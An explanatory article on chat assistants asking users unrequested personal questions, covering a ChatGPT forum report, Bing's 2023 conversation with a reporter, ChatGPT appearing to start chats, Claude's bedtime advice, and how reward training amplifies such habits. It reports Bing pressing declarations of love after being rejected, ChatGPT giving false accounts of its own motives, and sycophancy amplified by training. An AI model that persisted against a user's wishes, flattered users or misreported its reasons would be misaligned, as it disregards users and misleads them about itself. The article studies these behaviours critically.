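# When AI assistants ask users personal or philosophical questions nobody requested

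## What the behaviour is, shown in one conversation

A chat assistant is a program, built on a language model, that answers requests in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Most questions an assistant asks help with the request. If a user wants a flight, for example, the assistant asks for the date. But occasionally an assistant asks a user who came for practical help what they do for a living, or whether work gives life meaning. A question is unrequested if the user did not invite it and the task can be done without the answer.

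Few cases are well documented. Much of the relevant evidence comes from related behaviour, such as flattery or changes in an assistant's manner over a long conversation.

### A question about the postal service

In *O1-preview chatgpt started asking me about myself*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a ChatGPT user describes a conversation that probably took place in September 2024. The user asked a routine question about the United States Postal Service. The assistant answered, then asked what the user did for a living, why they had chosen that work and what they found rewarding about it. It remarked on something interesting or positive in each brief answer and then asked a more detailed question. After three questions the user asked why it wanted to know, and it said it was just curious and wanted to learn more. The user thanked it for its interest and said they needed to get back to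 their task. The assistant asked another question, and the user turned it off.

The user found the conversation pleasant, but it was also the first time ChatGPT had made them feel "slightly uncomfortable". They could not tell what the model was doing or why. According to the user's notes on the screenshots, ChatGPT began asking the questions after they had said their postal question was answered, so the user's replies could not have improved that answer.

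This evidence comes from one user and a few screenshots, and it is unclear which model was running. The user said it was o1-preview, which OpenAI released on September 12, 2024, as the first of a series that spends longer "thinking" before responding, for hard problems in science, coding and mathematics (OpenAI, 2024). But the screenshots were labelled GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. The user didn't know whether they had misremembered the model or whether the label had changed when they later restarted the chat and added an image. Another member explained how to look up the model behind a reply in the browser, but the thread contains no result. The screenshots also showed a record of the model's thinking, including 24 seconds on the postal question, which suggests it was o1-preview.

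Another member tried several times to reproduce the conversation, in the browser, on a phone and through the API (the interface other software uses to call the model), but never succeeded. When asked "Hi, how are you?", the models replied that they were well and offered help, but did not ask the question back. When asked about shipping, they gave long, detailed lists after five or six seconds of thinking, whereas the original screenshots showed a very short answer. When the member pushed for a personal, two-way conversation, the models said several times that they had no consciousness. The member could not rule out a glitch, but found it hard to believe that o1-preview had produced the exchange.

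That is a fair reason for doubt, but a weaker one than it looks. The member tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, but not GPT-4o, the model named on the label. A handful of attempts is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model behaved like this in one conversation out of a thousand, ten attempts would find nothing about 99% of the time.

The thread began between September 12 and October 1, 2024, assuming the forum numbers its topics in chronological order. Its title names o1-preview, which OpenAI released on September 12. Its topic number is lower than that of *OpenAI's CTO Mira Murati posted on X saying she is leaving*, where merefield (2024) replied on October 1. Murati had announced her departure on September 25, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024). No reply in the thread gives an explanation on OpenAI's behalf.

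### How developers make an assistant

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to make each word more likely given the words before it. Mathematically, training lowers the total of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the word at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. To write, the program picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

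At this stage, the model is not trained to be helpful, so it may follow a question about postage with either an answer or three more questions about postage, as on an FAQ page. The training text also contains a lot of human conversation, including people who finish their business and then ask each other about their jobs.

Post-training turns this into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations in which a user's turn is followed by the assistant's. They also score replies the model writes itself. This score is the reward signal, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. Developers don't write a rule for every situation. They adjust the model on very many replies at once, and the resulting habits carry over to situations that no example covered, including ordinary ones, such as when a user's question about the post has been answered.

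When someone opens a chat, the model also receives text that the user usually does not see. The developer, or an operator (a business that builds a product on another company's model), can place instructions called a system prompt before the conversation. These might tell the assistant to act as a travel agent or to keep answers short. ChatGPT can also draw on Memory, a feature that carries notes about the user from one chat to another. Both give the model more text to continue from without changing the numbers inside it, and the effect ends when someone removes that text.

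### Intended and emergent behaviour

A behaviour is intended if somebody specified it in written rules, training examples or the system prompt. It is emergent if training produced it without anyone specifying it. As used here, "emergent" implies nothing about consciousness or what a model wants.

A developer may train an assistant to be warm and find that it also asks users about their jobs. An outsider who sees only the conversation can't tell that the developer intended the warmth but not the questions.

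Members of the forum thread offered several explanations. One thought the model was reproducing a form of politeness, another that a model trained to chat will chat, and a third that it was maximising a reward for answers that appeal to people. In each case the questions would be emergent, though they would come from different parts of training. The member who failed to reproduce the exchange mentioned A/B testing, in which a company gives some users a different version of a product to compare results. In that case the questions could have been intended, at least as an experiment.

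Someone else suspected that the Memory feature might have stored a note saying the user likes people to ask about their work. They sensibly suggested checking whether the behaviour returns in a new chat, then repeating the same messages in another chat that opens by telling the model to ignore its memories. Nobody in the thread reports trying this. An ordinary software fault could also be the cause. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* reports that OpenAI blamed one that month when ChatGPT appeared to start conversations by itself.

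The assistant's own account, that it was curious, does not help to choose between these explanations. It produced that sentence by the same word-by-word process as the questions, and "just curious" is what a person would commonly say at that point. One conversation cannot settle the matter, but an emergent habit seems more likely than a deliberate design, mainly because the assistant carried on after the user had declined, and it is hard to see why a developer would ask for that.

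### Clarifying, personal and philosophical questions

A clarifying question is one whose answer changes how the assistant does the task. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) formalises this with an ambiguous request x that has several reasonable replies, y₁ … yₖ. For simplicity, the paper pairs each possible answer to the clarifying question with exactly one of those replies, so the user's answer settles which reply to give. In an example from *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the user asks "When did the first harry potter come out?" and the assistant responds "In which country?", since release dates can differ between countries.

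Whether such a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer would help. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) describes an earlier model by Rao and Daumé III that selects the question with the highest expected value of perfect information. Roughly, this is how much better the assistant would do, on average, if it knew the answer. Suppose a user asks the price of posting a parcel, and 70% of such users are posting within the United States and 30% abroad. A correct price scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (the figures are invented). An assistant that assumes the parcel is domestic scores 0.7 on average. One that asks first scores 1, minus the bother to the user, so the question is worth asking if the bother is less than 0.3. Asking "What do you do for a living?" gains nothing, because the right price is the same whatever the user says, so any bother makes the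 question a loss. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to current assistants, and its tests limit the number of clarifications.

The inconvenience of being asked a question matters even when the question is a good one. *ClarQ-LLM* discusses the request "Tell me about the source of the Nile", which could refer to the river or to a board game. A user who meant the river gets the answer sooner if the assistant doesn't ask which one, and the paper notes that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard often didn't ask. It appeared in September 2024, at about the time of the postal conversation, so the forum report doesn't fit the idea that assistants were simply asking too many questions of every kind.

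For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that the usefulness of a clarifying question depends on whether the information affects success and whether the user can realistically supply it. CLARITI, a small model trained on both criteria, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, although the study covered only single exchanges and used a language model as the judge. The second criterion doesn't exclude personal questions. People can nearly always say what they do for a living, so that question is excluded only when the answer wouldn't affect the task.

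Personal questions are about the user's life, work, health or feelings. Philosophical questions are about the user's opinion on a general matter, such as whether work gives life meaning. Both labels describe a question's subject, while "clarifying" describes its purpose, so a question can be both personal and clarifying.

### Four tests for a question

Four tests help to sort the questions an assistant asks:

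- Does the answer change the task?
- Did the user open the subject?
- How private is the information?
- Does the assistant stop when the user tells it to?

The research on clarification applies to the first of these. The rest are based on what people ordinarily expect from a stranger at a service desk, and on the fact that a company may keep what the user types. In the table, the first four questions follow a request about postage. An assistant that an operator has set up as a career coach asks the last.

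| Question | Changes the task? | User opened the subject? | How private? | If the user declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which country are you posting to?" | Yes, the price depends on it | Yes | Slightly | The assistant can give domestic and foreign prices |
| "Shall I compare prices?" | It adds an optional step | Yes, in broad terms | Not at all | The assistant leaves the comparison out |
| "What do you do for a living?" | No | No | Moderately | It should drop the subject; in the forum case it asked again |
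| "Does work give life meaning?" | No | No | It depends on the answer | It should drop the subject; the task loses nothing |
| "What do you find rewarding?" (career coach) | Yes, the advice depends on it | Yes, by seeking career advice | Moderately to very | The coach can work from skills or experience instead |

"Shall I compare prices?" is an offer phrased as a question. The assistant can fulfil the original request without an answer, but a "yes" gives it something useful to do, and the user can decline with one word. An offer at the end of every reply would become tiresome, but that is a different complaint from the one in the forum thread.

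The question about life's meaning is not a request for facts about the user, but an honest answer might reveal a religious belief, or a deep unhappiness at work that the user had not planned to discuss with a postal helper. The same question would be natural in a conversation the user had started about Aristotle's ethics.

The career coach asks nearly the same question that the postal user was asked. The answer was no use for the postal task, but it helps the coach decide which jobs to suggest, and a coach that avoided all personal questions would be a poor one. A developer who banned the wording to fix the postal conversation would make the coaching product worse. The coach still has to stop asking if the user says they would rather talk about salaries.

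The questions can also gradually become less relevant. In *ChatGPT asking personal questions*, a user asked about the warning signs of fainting. ChatGPT first asked reasonable questions about the user's own fainting, and eventually asked what they did to relax.

The most likely objection to the tests is that they are too strict about small talk. One member of the postal thread pointed out that in some places it is good manners to ask about the other person, and had heard that this is more common in Europe and puts some Americans off. A single question about someone's work may therefore be welcome even if it doesn't help with the task and the user never raised the subject. The objection does not apply to what happened next in the postal conversation, because the user had by then politely said they needed to get back to their task.

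## Cases reported from deployed assistants and what the developers said

Developers have commented publicly on three other cases covered by the press. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot told a reporter that it loved him. OpenAI blamed a software fault when ChatGPT asked a user about their first week at high school. An employee of Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed was a "character tic", meaning a mannerism that recurs where it doesn't fit.

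Only the ChatGPT question is close to an unrequested question as defined above. Bing questioned a reporter who had already spent a long time asking about its feelings, and Claude was giving advice.

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft said the purpose was to provide better search results, more complete answers and help with writing. It added that some people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned.

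On the evening of February 14, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. The newspaper published the whole transcript of roughly 10,000 words. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from people testing what the chatbot would say and wanted to test its boundaries himself.

Roose, not the chatbot, began the personal talk. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, read the transcript as literary scholars would read a dialogue. Bing was formal at first and described itself as a chat mode of a search engine. Roose then asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it would like to have. After four such questions, its language became emotional and repetitive, almost like a child's. It wrote that it would like to see the northern lights and asked whether Roose had ever seen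 them.

Bing also sometimes responded to one of Roose's questions with several of its own. When he asked who had trained it, it named Alice, Bob and Carol, which Roine and colleagues recognise as stock names from textbook examples. He asked for their surnames, and Bing gave them along with a short story about each person. He then asked whether the names were real, since he couldn't find them on the companies' websites. Bing said they were not, complained that its trainers hid their identities from it, and asked Roose whether he thought that was fair, right and enough. Both the complaint and the questions developed from the doubt Roose had raised about the names.

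Bing's questions to Roose became more personal as the conversation went on. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, find that Bing gave him more and more openings to talk about himself. After a passage about its "shadow self" (the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that they hide), it asked what he thought "about being a human" and about his own shadow self. Roose ignored these questions and asked whether Bing would be happier as a human. The paper applies politeness theory, which holds that people expect a question to get an answer, or at least an apology or a reason for not answering, but Roose mostly gave none of these.

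Bing then twice listed destructive things it might do, and each time the list disappeared from the screen, apparently because a safety filter had removed it. When Roose pressed it to continue, Bing accused him of manipulating it and told him to leave it alone, and he apologised. After more talk about its dangerous abilities, Bing asked whether he trusted and liked it, and he said he did. It then asked whether it could tell him a secret, and declared its love for him. Roose replied that he was happily married, but Bing contradicted him (Pringle, 2023, *‘I want to be alive 😈’*), and his attempts to change the subject failed.

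Late in the conversation he asked for help with buying a rake. Roine and colleagues treat this request as what broke the cycle, because Bing returned to its informative style. But according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a report by NPR, Bing listed what to consider when choosing a rake and then went back to writing that it just wanted to love him.

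Roose's conversation with Bing is the best documented of the three cases because anyone can read the transcript and see who raised each subject, but it is only one exchange, with a user who was deliberately pushing the chatbot. Roose had brought up feelings, and there was no task his answers could have helped with. Bing's questions about him look like the ordinary courtesy of returning a personal question, so they are weak evidence that it would have questioned a user who only wanted help buying a rake. Its declarations of love are a clearer failure because they continued after he rejected them.

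Other testers had trouble with more practical requests. One asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and, when the user corrected it, called them rude and demanded an apology. It also repeatedly insulted the appearance of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler. In both cases the chatbot made the user the subject of the conversation, though neither involved personal questions.

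#### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love. Mollman (2023) reports in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that Scott said the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality, and that Microsoft might try limiting conversation length.

Microsoft published its first-week post on Wednesday night, according to GeekWire. That was the day after Roose's conversation and the night before his column appeared. Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". It suggested two causes. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes copies the user's tone. Microsoft thought the second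 took so much prompting that most people would never see it.

Jones and colleagues argue that the declaration of love followed from the conversation. Roose had been asking for secrets and offering friendship, and a confession of love is both secret and intimate. They concede that this is conjecture because they can't see inside the model. The transcript does show that Bing often copied Roose, and that this sometimes led it to ask questions. When Roose asked whether Bing had an ulterior motive, Bing asked him the same question in the same words.

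Roine and colleagues offer a broader theory, which they call affirmative narration. They argue that training for engagement has taught the chatbot to accept whatever the user offers, cast itself and the user in a familiar story, and keep building on it. The theory fits the love story and the complaint about the trainers, but it fits the quarrel poorly because Bing was contradicting Roose and asking him to end the conversation. The paper is based on a reading of transcripts, so it can't establish what Microsoft or OpenAI trained the model to do.

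#### The cap on conversation length

Within a week of Roose's conversation, Microsoft announced in a second post with the same main title that it had capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a user's question and Bing's reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, Bing told the user to start a new topic, and the model began again without the earlier text. Roose remembered an earlier maximum of about 11 replies, but the post mentions only the five-turn session limit.

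Microsoft justified the size of the cap with its usage data. The vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap would therefore have little effect on most people, but it also limited those whose long conversations were going well.

The cap on conversation length would certainly have cut Roose's conversation short. He asked three questions about the chatbot's identity before any about its feelings, so its tone changed no earlier than about the seventh exchange, and the declaration of love came much later. A user who started with the questions about feelings could have got the same change of tone in four or five exchanges. The chatbot still copied the user's tone under the cap, but the effect had less time to build up.

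Microsoft also seems to have restricted the subjects Bing would discuss. Roose noticed that Bing had become very unwilling to talk about its feelings, rules or programming. NPR found that it now responded to many questions by politely refusing to continue the conversation.

Microsoft soon raised the limits. Many testers had asked for longer chats, partly to search more effectively, and Microsoft wrote that it wanted to bring them back responsibly. The figures for the later limits come from Microsoft's posts and from its executives' posts on Twitter, which Digital Trends and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* reproduce or report.

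| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft added a counter to Bing that showed users how much of the session they had used, and let them choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. It also relaxed some of its caution, and its release notes announce changes to behaviour that had unnecessarily constrained Bing's answers or made them seem defensive.

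Microsoft had first traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. By mid-March it allowed sessions longer than 15 questions, and by June it allowed 30. The company apparently came to think it could make long conversations safe enough. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, credited the March 8 increase to steady engineering progress, but his announcement did not describe the changes, so outsiders could not tell how much of the progress was in the model itself and how much was in the restrictions around it.

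Mehdi also told NPR that the bad conversations were a handful among a million tester previews. This may understate how common they were, because few of those testers held conversations long enough to go wrong. He did not give the share of long conversations that went wrong, which would be more useful.

He and Scott both argued that a company can find such problems only by letting the public use the product. Some critics in NPR's report thought more laboratory testing might have caught them, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the release irresponsible. The critics' argument is stronger. Mehdi said Microsoft hadn't expected people to talk to Bing for hours about personal matters, but testers could have tried a two-hour conversation in a laboratory.

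### ChatGPT and the first week at high school, September 2024

In 2024, people expected ChatGPT to wait for the user to write first. On the weekend of September 14 and 15, a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a screenshot of a conversation that ChatGPT seemed to have started. It asked "How was your first week at high school?" and whether SentuBill had settled in well. When SentuBill asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT said that it had, that it wanted to check in, and that it could let the user start conversations in future.

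A second Reddit user said that a week after they asked ChatGPT about some health symptoms, it asked how they were feeling and how the symptoms were progressing. The user said this had badly frightened them. Tech.co also quotes a person who welcomed the idea of an assistant that showed this kind of care.

People disagreed about whether the screenshot was genuine. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* reports that some publications said they had confirmed the exchange from its log on ChatGPT's website. But Benjamin de Kraker, an AI developer, showed in a video that a user could produce a very similar log. He wrote custom instructions (a user's standing directions to ChatGPT) telling it to question the user straight away, sent a first message and then deleted that message. The remaining conversation looked as if ChatGPT had started it. So although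 the log shows that ChatGPT wrote the question, it doesn't rule out that a user had told it to.

OpenAI told Futurism, which published Tangermann's article, that it had fixed an issue in which ChatGPT appeared to start conversations. The company said this happened when a user's message did not send properly and reached the model blank. The model tried to answer anyway, and either gave a generic response or drew on ChatGPT's memory of the user.

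This explanation fits the details well. A model that receives a blank message still has to produce a reply, and it has little to base one on except its instructions and any stored notes about the user. If a note records that the user is about to start high school, a question about the first week is a natural continuation, as is a question about symptoms if a note mentions them. OpenAI's statement makes SentuBill's screenshot more believable, since a forger would have had to imitate a real fault by luck, but it doesn't authenticate the screenshot.

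If OpenAI is right, ChatGPT was replying to a message that looked empty, and its own explanation, that it had decided to check in on the user, was false. Like "just curious" in the postal conversation, that explanation did not help the user identify the cause.

The fault explains why ChatGPT wrote when the user seemed to have said nothing. It doesn't fully explain why ChatGPT asked a friendly personal question instead of saying that the message was empty and asking the user to resend it. That choice came from the model's habits. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether the fix stopped messages from arriving blank or changed how the model answered them. If it only stopped the blank messages, the model's tendency to ask such questions remained but had fewer occasions to appear.

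The question about school does poorly on the four tests given earlier. The user had given the assistant no task that the answer could affect and had not raised the subject in that conversation, even if they had mentioned it in an earlier one. The question about symptoms was more private. Someone may be glad to discuss a health problem once but not want the assistant to bring it up a week later.

This fault probably doesn't explain the postal conversation, although the two reports date from about the same time. ChatGPT was receiving the postal user's messages and replying to them sensibly, and it kept asking questions after reading them.

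### Claude's advice to go to sleep, spring 2026

People use Claude, a general-purpose assistant, for long working sessions as well as conversation. In spring 2026, users complained that it kept telling them to rest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit over several months, most recently on May 13. Sometimes Claude wrote only "get some rest". At other times it was more insistent, and it ordered one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight".

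The reminders often came at the wrong time of day. One user wrote that Claude often gave them at about 8:30 a.m. and suggested resuming work in the morning. Some people found the reminders thoughtful and others annoying.

This behaviour belongs with the other cases because a user comes with a task and the assistant, unasked, brings up the user's body and habits. Claude didn't ask a question here, and the user didn't have to reveal anything.

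There is good evidence that the behaviour existed, since many people reported it independently and somebody at the company confirmed it. There is much less evidence of how common it was. Hundreds of posts could reflect a large or very small share of long sessions, depending on how many sessions there were, and people who never heard the advice had no reason to post.

Anthropic did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s request for comment. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that Claude's habit of telling users to go to sleep was a "bit of a character tic" that the company knew about and hoped to fix in future models. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* reports that he also said Claude often told him to sleep during the day too, and could be "too coddling at times". The article says Anthropic regards the habit as an unintended side effect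 of its safety training. In the quoted remarks, McAllister implies that the habit is unintended but doesn't mention safety training.

Users suspected that Anthropic had added the reminders on purpose, either for people's wellbeing or to save computing power by getting them to log off. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much someone has been using it and because Anthropic had just made a deal for a large amount of extra computing capacity. The second reason is weak, since a company can buy capacity and still want to save it. The reminders came at the wrong hours, which counts against a deliberate wellbeing feature, since anyone building one would presumably give it access to the time. The timing doesn't count against the theory about computing power, because a user who logs off at 8:30 in the morning saves as much as one who logs off at midnight.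 McAllister's remark does count against that theory, unless he was misleading people about what the company wanted.

The experts *Fortune* consulted proposed other causes. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought Claude was repeating phrases that appear in similar situations in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that the cause was a hidden system prompt or the limit on how much text a model can process at once. He said a model may start to produce closing phrases such as "good night" as a conversation approaches that limit.

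When the advice appears could help distinguish these explanations. If the limit on text were responsible, the advice should cluster near the end of very long sessions, whatever the hour. If Claude were repeating familiar phrases, the advice should appear more often after the user mentions being tired or working late. Anthropic could check this in its records, and users could start by noting when the advice appears. Derikiants said a definite answer would need research by Anthropic.

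McAllister did not promise an immediate change. When *Fortune* published its article in mid-May, the company still only hoped to fix the problem in future models, and people using the current ones had to put up with the advice or tell Claude to stop.

### Comparing the developers' verdicts

The three remedies required very different amounts of understanding. Microsoft could cap conversations even though its technology chief said he did not know why Bing had declared its love. OpenAI had to find out that messages were arriving blank before it could fix the fault. Anthropic has the hardest job, because removing a habit from future models means changing the training that produces it, preferably without making Claude indifferent to a user who really is exhausted.

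The two cases also differed in urgency. Bing insulted people and told a married man that he was unhappy, and Microsoft acted within days. Claude's advice was mostly a nuisance, and users had been reporting it for months when McAllister commented. Waiting for a new model is reasonable for a nuisance but would not have been for Bing's behavior.

All three accounts come from people with a stake in the product, and outsiders can check them only in part. The Bing transcript is public, so scholars could dispute Microsoft's account of it. Users can confirm that Claude gets the hour wrong, which supports the explanation that the habit is unintended. OpenAI's explanation is the hardest to test, because any evidence of blank messages would be in the company's own systems. It is also the most convenient for the developer, since a software fault suggests that the model behaved normally. The explanation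 is probably true, but it describes what triggered ChatGPT's question better than the question itself.

In the table, "character tic" is the phrase of an Anthropic employee. The verdicts classify what each developer said and did.

| Case | What the assistant did | Evidence | Developer's explanation | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Asked a reporter about himself after he had asked about its feelings, then declared love and would not drop it | Full published transcript of one conversation, with a user who was testing limits | Long sessions confuse the model, and it copies the user's tone | A cap of five exchanges per session, raised to 30 by June | Failure needing an immediate limit |
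| ChatGPT, September 2024 | Appeared to write first and asked about school; in a second report, about health | A disputed screenshot and a second user's account; OpenAI confirmed the general problem | The model was answering messages that had arrived blank | A fix, which OpenAI did not describe | Software fault |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Told users to sleep, often at the wrong hour | Hundreds of user reports, confirmed by an employee | "Character tic", cause not established | Nothing at once; the company hoped to fix it in future models | Unwanted habit |

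## How training can make unrequested questions more frequent

Anthropic hoped to rid future models of Claude's habit of giving bedtime advice, which makes sense only if the habit comes from training. Developers can train a habit into a model unintentionally, because when they reward good replies, they also reward whatever tends to come with them, such as a friendly question at the end.

No developer appears to have traced an assistant's personal questions to a cause in its training. But the mathematics of reward shows how training could produce such a habit, and OpenAI has traced the origins of another habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, in unusual detail.

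### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a developer shows raters two replies to a question about postage. Both give the right price, but one also asks what the user does for a living. Slightly more than half of the raters pick the reply with the question because it seems friendlier. Picking it has no downside for them, since they don't have to answer the question.

From many such comparisons the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the two formulas that matter here. The first, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in score into the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B:

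P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The developer adjusts the reward model until the formula fits the raters' choices. If raters preferred the reply with the personal question 55% of the time, its score has to be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

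The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the old model's probabilities. The penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and a number called β (beta) sets its size. The second formula gives the best possible balance between score and penalty:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

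The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the probabilities are scaled so that they add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula by dividing the objective by β and rearranging it. This leaves a measure of the distance between the new model and the right-hand side, and that distance is smallest when the two are the same.

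Suppose β is 0.1 and 10% of the old model's replies ended in a personal question. A difference of 0.20 in score multiplies the odds of such a reply by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so the raters' slight preference increases the share of these replies from 10% to about 45%.

All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Raters who prefer the question | β | Share before training | Share after training |
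|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 10% | 86% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Training with a weak penalty can turn a slight majority into a near-universal habit, while a strong penalty keeps the model almost unchanged. If personal questions are initially very rare, they stay rare even after their odds rise sevenfold, so the model could have a habit of this kind even though the forum member failed to reproduce the postal conversation.

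Rafailov and colleagues' own method trains the assistant directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It optimizes for the same balance, so it doesn't remove the effect.

The example assumes that the two kinds of reply are equally good in every other way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, for any trait a reply either has or lacks, training makes the trait more frequent exactly when the average of e^(score/β) is higher among replies that have it than among those that lack it. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training described above, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

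This condition can hold even if replies with the trait score lower on average, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose nine in ten personal questions are slightly unwelcome and score 0.1 less than a plain reply, while the tenth succeeds and scores 0.5 more. The questions score lower on average, but with β at 0.1, training raises their share of replies from 10% to about 63%, and nearly all of them are the successful kind. That would be fine if the reward model reliably scored welcome questions higher than ones that merely resemble them.

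Shapira and colleagues' proof is idealised because it lets the model's probabilities for each prompt take any value, whereas real training only approximates the best balance. Their experiments still support the general idea. Rewards often differed between replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

They also point out that this kind of training amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias has to come from the scores. There is good evidence that sycophancy starts with the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

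### What raters think of closing questions

The best available evidence on questions suggests the opposite. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. A language model judged which reply in each pair showed each of 40 traits more strongly, and the researchers compared its judgements with the votes, which date from June to August 2024.

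Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. It multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait made a difference. Better-structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater length scored 0.16. Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to −0.02), which put it among the five most disfavoured traits. The reply with the closing question lost roughly three more votes than it won in every 100 pairs.

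Voters may have had a clearer preference than a figure that small suggests. If closing questions affected the vote in 30 pairs out of 100, voters rejected them in about 55% of those pairs, the reverse of the worked example. If they affected the vote in only 10, voters rejected them in about 65% of those pairs. In either case, training on these votes alone should have made closing questions rarer.

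The result is a correlation, so replies that end in a question may have lost because they asked for details instead of answering. The study also counts follow-up questions of every kind. Most of these are presumably offers or requests for clarification, and raters may feel differently about questions about their work or beliefs.

Some newer assistants ask more closing questions than GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts to ten models and compared each reply with GPT-4o's. GPT-5-Chat scored +0.46, which means that for every 100 prompts, there were roughly 46 more where only GPT-5-Chat ended with a question than where only GPT-4o did. Claude Opus 4.7 scored +0.23. GPT-5.1-Chat, which came after GPT-5-Chat, was about level with GPT-4o. When the researchers had a model from another company judge the replies, these scores changed by a tenth or less.

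Something other than the average Arena voter's preferences must have caused the increase. The developers may have trained on other people's ratings, or deliberately included the offers in their example conversations. A minority of very successful questions could also have caused it, as in the calculation above. The public data don't show which of these happened, but the large swing between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat shows that developers can change the rate of closing questions from one release to the next.

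### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the complaints prompted a search for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

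A few months later, employees and users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

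The goblin mentions came partly from the system prompt behind the Nerdy personality. It described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" with a passion for knowledge, philosophy and critical thinking, and it told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. Such a prompt could easily lead to an occasional goblin, but mentions had been increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

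OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs the model had produced during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

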